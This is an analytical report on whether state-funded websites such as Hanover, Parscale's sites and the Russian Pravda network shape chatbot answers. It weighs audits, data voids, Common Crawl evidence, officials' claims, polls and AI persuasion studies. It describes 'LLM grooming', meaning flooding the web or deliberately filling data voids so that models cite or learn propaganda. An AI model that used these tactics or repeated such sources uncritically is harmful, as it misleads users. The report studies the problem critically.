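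Perplexity spokesperson Beejoli Shah told Drop Site that the company built its product to give answers with links to several sources so that people can read the original text and reach their own conclusions. Perplexity's chatbot later gave Cleveland-Stout much the same response about Hanover, but Shah's statement is the company's considered position. A short label next to the link would tell users about the funding without making them visit the site.

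### Whether Copilot and Gemini were "trained" on the sites

Responsible Statecraft wrote in August that Drop Site had found that many chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, had been "successfully trained" on data from Parscale's websites. That would be much more serious than a few citations, but Drop Site's evidence doesn't establish it.

Part of the evidence comes from the web archive Common Crawl. Drop Site searched it with Anthropic's Claude Fable model and checked a sample of the results by hand. The search found 912 captures of the network's pages between January and June 2026, including 220 from Paxpoint and 158 from Allyvia. A capture is one saved copy, so the same page can count more than once. At about 2 billion pages a month, Common Crawl would have saved about 12 billion pages in that period, so the network's captures made up about one in 13 million. A capture also doesn't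 show that Google or Microsoft used the page.

The rest of the evidence comes from questions that the chatbots appeared to answer without searching. Drop Site saw the strongest signs of knowledge of the sites in Gemini and Copilot, some in Perplexity, and none in ChatGPT or Claude.

At least two other things could produce such a pattern. Gemini and Copilot can both search the web, and a user can't always tell whether they have. The models could also have learned the same arguments elsewhere, because Israeli officials and their supporters were making them long before October 2025. Comparing the models with ones from before the sites existed would have helped to rule this out.

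Copilot's result in particular looks more like an effect of search than of training. Microsoft has long relied heavily on OpenAI's models for Copilot. If the version Drop Site tested still ran on one, training would not easily explain why Copilot showed the pattern and ChatGPT did not, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, could. Microsoft also develops its own models, so this is only a reason to doubt that training was the cause.

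The negative result for ChatGPT is slightly informative. Unlike the Hanover reports, the Clock Tower sites were online before OpenAI finished collecting data for GPT-5.5, the model ChatGPT used in July. But they were online for only the last few months of data collection, and OpenAI's crawler may not have visited them in that time.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known attempt at LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of material so that language models repeat its claims. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), it published more than 3.6 million articles that year, or about 10,000 a day. Its content is almost entirely republished from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains.

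Some people who spread Russian propaganda say openly that they want to influence AI. Sadeghi quotes John Mark Dougan, whom she calls a Kremlin propagandist, telling a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

Two months later her employer, NewsGuard, published the audit behind most later claims that this was working. It tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, as Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* describes. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, so ChatGPT's rate could have been much higher or lower.

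Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got very different figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. A chatbot used a Pravda link to support a false claim in just four answers.

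### How the choice of questions produces the gap

The appendix to the study, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, gives the number of links for each question. Grouping them by type shows how much the wording mattered:

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" | 96 | 0 |
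| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found in Pravda articles | "Are US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia?" | 160 | 20 |

Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, and Grok gave the other six. All 28 were among Copilot's 32 answers to four of the questions. None of its 24 answers to the broad questions linked to Pravda. A tester could have accurately reported, on the same day, that Copilot cited Russian propaganda 88% of the time or never, depending on which questions they chose.

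NewsGuard also prompts chatbots in different ways. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes the three it used in a 2024 audit. Testers asked a neutral question about a claim, asked for more information as if the claim were true, or posed as someone who wanted help producing disinformation. To take invented figures, suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 5% of its answers to neutral questions, 25% of its answers to leading ones and 70% of its answers to people who ask for propaganda. The average is 33%, far above the 5% for someone asking in good faith, so NewsGuard's figure and the Harvard one could both be right.

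NewsGuard's approach makes sense for finding out how a chatbot can fail, which an AI company would want to know, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

The Harvard study used only thirteen questions and left out six of the chatbots that an audit of ten would include. Its figures also describe the models of early 2025. Later that year, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) informally tested ChatGPT and Copilot on two of the NewsGuard claims, including the one about the effigy. Both chatbots rejected the claims, but the test covered only a handful of answers.

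### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the Pravda links better than grooming does. The network's sites turned up where reliable outlets had published little or nothing. If the network had succeeded in grooming the models, the researchers argue, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of questions.

This is good evidence that Pravda had not broadly corrupted chatbots. It is weaker evidence that the campaign had failed, because people can create data voids deliberately, as Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge. A propagandist can invent a story that nobody else has covered, then fill the void. Which term applies makes little difference to a user who asks about secret laboratories in Armenia and gets a link to Pravda.

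Data voids also don't explain all the false answers. Gemini supported false claims in about 14 answers, two-thirds of the total, but never linked to Pravda. It might have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or made a mistake. The researchers think Gemini is unlikely to have invented the claims, because several chatbots supported the same ones, but they couldn't rule it out.

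Blocking the network's domains has had mixed results. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. The Harvard researchers still got 28 answers with Pravda links from Copilot in late April, so the change can't have been complete. Some developers also filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a pipeline that excludes the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions.

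### The audits of 2026

NewsGuard continues to find that chatbots repeat false claims fairly often. In January, 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated ten false claims from the news more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In July, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that chatbots repeated pro-China claims 24% of the time in English and the same claims 33% of the time in Mandarin. They attribute the difference to the larger share of Chinese state media among the Mandarin pages that chatbots can find.

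Those July figures cover what NewsGuard calls typical user prompts, which presumably exclude requests for propaganda. If so, such requests can't explain the whole gap between NewsGuard and the Harvard study. Much of the rest is probably due to which claims were tested, since NewsGuard looks for falsehoods that are already spreading, and fact-checkers may not have checked all of them.

*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, against 24% for Western ones. The rates differed mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. These refusals count as failures and may be censorship, but they don't spread the claims.

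Refusals also complicate comparisons over time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that between August 2024 and August 2025, AI companies gave their chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes made the chatbots more useful but also gave them more chances to repeat something false.

Chatbots did better in NPR's test of late August 2026 than in NewsGuard's own audits. The test used claims that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. However, chatbots still cite Russian propaganda. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported a new case in July. These figures are all based on different claims, chatbots and definitions, so they can't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

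### A Russia-linked institute made with ChatGPT

The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August promoted the International Burke Institute, which looks more like Hanover. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the institute's website, which has research papers, an index of national sovereignty that praises Russia, and a list of affiliated experts. At least three of those experts had ties to the Council, and none of them had heard of the institute. The campaign's operators used ChatGPT to write their social media posts.

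Those posts mostly got few views, and OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of level three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. The scale measures reach among people, so it doesn't show whether chatbots cited the institute's papers. Hanover could likewise have almost no human readers and still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

### What this makes likely for Hanover

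Judging by Clock Tower X and Pravda, ChatGPT would cite Hanover mostly when a question closely matched one of its reports, and seldom when someone asked broadly about the war. Perplexity would probably cite it more often than ChatGPT. In the Harvard study, none of ChatGPT's 104 answers linked to Pravda, even though Pravda is a large network. Those answers came from only 13 questions, though, so ChatGPT could easily have cited Pravda on others.

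Politico's result is therefore a little surprising. ChatGPT cited Hanover within about a week of Hanover's main run of reports, and nobody has shown it doing the same for Parscale's sites. Hanover's question headlines may have worked better than ordinary blog posts, or Politico's questions may have been closer to those headlines. OpenAI could also have changed how ChatGPT searches between April and August. The tests of Parscale's sites were too small to show that Hanover did better.

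Comparisons with Pravda are least useful for predicting how a chatbot will treat a source it has cited. Pravda spreads false claims that fact-checkers can refute. When chatbots linked to it in the Harvard study, they nearly always avoided endorsing the claim, although ten of the 34 answers presented it as a matter of "conflicting reports". The statement that no court has ruled on war crimes in Gaza is true, so there is no fact-check refuting it for ChatGPT to find. ChatGPT might be less likely to cite Hanover than Copilot was to cite Pravda, but more likely to repeat what it read there.

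ChatGPT might also find Israeli-funded sites other than Hanover. In September, Thakker (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on one that appeared to be designed for chatbots. Reporters have mostly tested these projects one at a time. If ChatGPT retrieved a Hanover report together with pages from Allyvia and Fact Signal, it could treat them as three independent sources that agree. A test that blocked only Hanover would then miss most of their combined effect.

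## What Israeli officials and critics said about the results

On 27 August 2026, Ynet published Hebrew and English versions of a story about Hanover by Israel Wullman. The Hebrew headline says the Israeli effort to influence ChatGPT "failed", and the summary below it says officials admit that millions were invested with results so far "far from impressive". The English version went online three and a half hours later. In its summary, critics say the strategy "may shape chatbot answers" while Israel's standing with Americans keeps falling. That summary does not mention a failure or any officials.

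These officials were probably talking about Brad Parscale's work and American public opinion, and they spoke several weeks before Hanover's main run of reports. So although their government paid for the campaign, their admission of failure is probably weak evidence about Hanover's results.

### Where the admission came from

The Hebrew summary doesn't identify the officials, explain what results they had hoped for, or make clear whether they were judging Hanover or Israel's wider effort. Wullman took much of his material from the Guardian's investigation, which had come out the day before and included several complaints by unnamed Israeli officials. Those complaints are the likeliest source of the admission. Three of them are very similar:

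| Outlet | Speaker | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Time, 14 July | "An Israeli official familiar with the arrangement" with Parscale | "We have paid him lots of money", but "things have only gotten worse" |
| Ynet, July | An Israeli official | The government "paid a lot of money, but the situation only got worse" |
| Kan, Israel's public broadcaster | "Another official", on Parscale | "We paid him a lot of money", followed by a question about what he had done with it |

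The first quotation comes from Ynetnews' account of the Time article, and the other two from the Guardian. In Time, the official also asked what Parscale had done with the money, so all three quotations may come from one official rather than three. Israeli outlets could have translated Time's quotation into Hebrew, and the Guardian could then have translated it back into English, which would explain the small differences. Several officials could also have made the same complaint to reporters.

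The Guardian cites one clearly separate source, a former senior figure in Israel's public diplomacy who told Ynet that the affair was "a terrible hoax on the scale of Pollard". This sounds like a complaint about diplomacy rather than chatbots, because the case of Jonathan Pollard, an American analyst who spied for Israel, badly damaged relations with Washington.

Wullman may have had his own sources in August. But if an official had told him that Hanover itself had failed, that would have been the biggest news in his story, and the English summary would probably have mentioned it.

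### What the officials meant by results

Time reported that Benjamin Netanyahu's government hired Parscale to improve Israel's standing among American conservatives, and that support kept falling among younger Republicans and the public as a whole. The official's phrase "gotten worse" refers to this loss of support. Parscale's contract also covered chatbots, but the official didn't mention them in the quoted complaint.

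The officials were also unhappy that the campaign may have strained relations with Washington. After the United States and Iran reached a temporary ceasefire deal in June, a senior American official noticed several pro-Trump influencers posting nearly identical criticism of it. Some people in the Trump administration suspected that Israel's campaign was now working against the president. Parscale strongly denied trying to undermine Trump's policies. *Inside Israel's costly US influence operation* (Eichner, 2026) lists the same two failures: Israel's image hadn't improved, and tensions with Washington may have deepened. The summary of the article's Hebrew version attributes the verdict of "meagre" results to experts, so even the July coverage doesn't rest only on officials.

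Much of the money paid for things other than chatbots, so an official could call it wasted without knowing anything about ChatGPT's answers. Ynetnews, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes millions of AI-written text messages sent to Americans under names such as Emma and Sarah. Sparkfire, the company that managed them, had received $6.5 million by mid-May, several times the value of Piro's contracts. One recipient, the artist Beth Surdut, noticed that each reply rephrased what she had just written. The Guardian found another campaign, Freedom Not Terror, whose video had 28.1 million views on YouTube but whose TikTok account had 425 followers.

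### How much weight the admission deserves

Israeli officials may have information about the results that outsiders don't. Parscale told the Journal that one goal of his work was to learn what worries people about Israel and report their responses to the Israeli government, and he regularly travelled to Israel to brief officials. Piro's April work order set aside money for measurement. If a contractor had shown the government that chatbots were not using its websites, an official could have known this long before any journalist.

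None of the quoted officials mentions such a figure, though. An official also risks little by blaming a contractor anonymously. Control of the public diplomacy budget had passed to Eran Shayovitch and the Foreign Ministry's director general, and officials who lost influence in that change would have had a motive to call the spending a failure. This motive is speculation, because nobody outside the newsrooms knows who spoke.

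Even if officials were judging Hanover in late August, only three weeks had passed since the main run of reports began, and Politico had exposed the site after eight days. That is long enough to see whether ChatGPT's search cites a website, but much too short to judge whether the reports will end up in a future model or change anyone's view of Israel. The Hebrew summary qualifies its claim with "so far", but the headline has no such qualification.

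The officials more likely meant the wider programme than Piro's work alone, mainly because the July complaints were about the wider programme. Their reference to "millions" is weaker evidence, because the Hebrew summary doesn't specify a currency. Piro's two work orders come to $1 million, which is about 3 million shekels at the exchange rate the Guardian uses. If the summary means dollars, the officials must have had something larger in mind, such as Parscale's $46.5 million contract.

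### The size of the wider programme

Piro's share of Israel's spending on public diplomacy is tiny. According to JTA's *Israel just quintupled its PR budget to $730 million* (2026), Israeli lawmakers approved roughly $730 million for public diplomacy in the 2026 budget, up from $150 million in 2025. The 2025 figure was already about 20 times the pre-war level.

The Guardian gives different figures, reporting that Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar allocated 545 million shekels ($181.6 million) on taking office and a further 2 billion shekels ($666.3 million) for 2026 and 2027 together. The 545 million shekels are probably the same allocation as the $150 million, since they would have been worth that much at about 3.6 shekels to the dollar. If the 2 billion shekels cover two years, however, Israel is spending about $333 million a year, less than half of JTA's figure. The Journal, citing Sa'ar,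 also gives more than $700 million for 2026 alone, so the 2 billion shekels seem more likely to cover one year. Piro's $1 million is about 0.14% of the larger annual figure and 0.3% of the smaller one.

Gizmodo cites Politico's estimate that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 to influence opinion in the United States, and $1 billion worldwide. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute told the Journal that Israel is on track to spend more than any other country on influence work in the United States that the federal government knows about.

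One Israeli official has discussed the limits of this spending under his own name. Israel Bachar, a consul in the United States and former political strategist, told JTA that he blames the shift against Israel on "sociological changes in America that have nothing to do with us" more than on messaging. He thinks bringing pastors and politicians to Israel works, but only for those who make the trip, and he wants more money for sitcoms and films. His doubts are about public opinion too, and he expressed them in April, months before the Hanover reports.

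### What the critics said

Critics of the campaign disagree about whether it works, partly because they mean different things by "work".

Margaret DeReus is the executive director of the Institute for Middle East Understanding, an American group that supports Palestinian rights. She told 404 Media that Hanover was the newest version of what Israel had done for decades. She said "it isn't working" because "no amount of chatbot manipulation" could reverse the growth in public support for Palestinian freedom. She didn't cite a test of any chatbot, and her claim about American opinion could be true even if ChatGPT repeated Hanover's arguments.

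The headline of Porath's article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet very critical of the Israeli government, includes the word "flailing". The word suggests a desperate and badly aimed effort, which fits Porath's account of a government that can no longer rely on traditional lobbying and is putting huge sums into AI instead. But he evidently doesn't consider the effort harmless, since he also writes that many people take chatbots' answers as fact and use them to settle disputes. His account of Hanover relies on the Guardian's investigation, so the headline is a judgement on the same August evidence and doesn't show that Hanover had stopped appearing in ChatGPT's answers by October.

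Cleveland-Stout told the Guardian that Hanover "is and will continue to have success" at influencing chatbots' responses, but that Israel's contractors are "not changing the polls, which is what Israel actually cares about". The "critics" in Wullman's English summary may be Cleveland-Stout alone, because the summary follows his view so closely.

The second half of his verdict is easy to support, but the first half goes further than the published evidence unless being cited counts as influencing a response. He also predicted continued success before anyone could know how OpenAI would react to the exposure.

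The strongest claim of success concerns Parscale's websites. In the Drop Site article on the Quincy Institute's website, Cleveland-Stout reports that disinformation experts who reviewed his analysis think the effort is working, and he concludes that tens of millions of Americans are increasingly likely to get manipulated answers. Tens of millions of Americans do use chatbots, but a handful of test questions can't show how many of them ask about Israel and get an answer based on one of these sites.

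Cleveland-Stout worries more about what future models will learn in training than about the present effect. The Guardian found 294 entries for seven of Parscale's sites in the July index of the web archive Common Crawl, but none for Hanover. Most of Hanover's reports went online after that crawl had closed. So this fear had not come true for Hanover by July, but later crawls may have picked up the site.

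Craig Holman, who works on government ethics at the campaign group Public Citizen, objects to Parscale's work regardless of its results. He told the Washington Examiner in March that Israel was making "secretive efforts to shape the public dialogue", and he called the manipulation of search results one more step in a lobbying blitz. He was not speaking about Hanover.

### What Americans think of Israel

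The polls behind these verdicts ask several different questions:

| Pollster | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | February 2026 | Whether people sympathise more with Israelis or Palestinians | 36% chose the Israelis; the Palestinians led for the first time |
| Pew | April 2026 | Opinion of Israel | 60% unfavourable |
| AP-NORC | 7 July 2026 | Whether Israel's military actions in Gaza constitute genocide | 31% said yes (52% of Democrats) |
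| Pew | July 2026 | Opinion of Israel's government and of the Israeli people | 69% unfavourable to the government; 42% to the people |

The Jerusalem Post reports Pew's July figures, and the Guardian reports the other three polls. In Pew's April poll, 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, as did 70% of those under 50. Axios gives the overall figure for the same question a year earlier as 53%. Pew's July figure of 69% isn't comparable because it measures views of the Israeli government, which people can dislike more than they dislike the country.

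People disagree about the cause of the decline. Netanyahu told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in May that the decline "correlates almost 100%" with the rise of social media. If he is right, spending on online content makes some sense. Cleveland-Stout thinks that Israel's policies are the cause and that the government treats "a political problem as a marketing one". The correlation isn't enough to show who is right, because many other things happened over the same years, including the wars in Gaza and Iran.

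### Why the polls can't measure Hanover's effect

All four polls came out before 6 August, so they can't show any effect of Hanover's main run of reports. Later polls wouldn't help much either. Opinion of Israel could keep falling because of news from Gaza even if ChatGPT had become more favourable to Israel, and might have fallen faster without that change. It could also recover after a peace agreement even if Hanover's reports had no effect on ChatGPT's answers.

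The likely numbers are also far too small. About half of Americans use chatbots, according to Gizmodo. Suppose that a fifth of those users ask ChatGPT one question about Gaza, and that Hanover's reports change the framing of 0.25% of the answers, the hypothetical rate used earlier:

0.50 × 0.20 × 0.0025 = 0.00025

That is one American in 4,000. If all of them had an unfavourable view of Israel and gave it up after reading the answer, Pew's 60% would fall to 59.975%. If the rate of changed answers were ten times higher, it would fall to 59.75%. Both drops are smaller than the margin of error of an ordinary national poll, which is a few percentage points.

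Officials may be right that Israel's image got worse, and DeReus's argument may be right too, but we can learn almost nothing about ChatGPT from either claim.

### How far chatbots can move political views

Chatbots can change people's minds when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to language models that were told to persuade them, covering more than 700 political issues. A conversation moved people's views roughly 40 to 50% more than a short persuasive message written by the same model. Models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with facts and figures, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

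In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

The people in both experiments were talking to a chatbot that had taken a side, could answer each objection as they raised it, and could keep choosing new arguments, so the results don't prove that Hanover is dangerous. Someone who asks ChatGPT about starvation in Gaza gets an answer that isn't meant to persuade them, and it may draw one sentence from a Hanover report and the next from a UN report. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the conversations with a written message, and their results suggest that a good part of the effect comes from the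 back-and-forth, which a cited web page can't provide.

A single source could matter more than this implies. Hanover's reports are full of figures, the kind of material that worked best in the British experiment. People may also be less wary of a slant in an answer that seems neutral than of a chatbot openly arguing for a candidate. Researchers could test this by showing people one of two ChatGPT answers about Gaza and then asking what they think happened there. The answers would be identical except that one would open with the lack of a court verdict and the other with the UN commission's findings.
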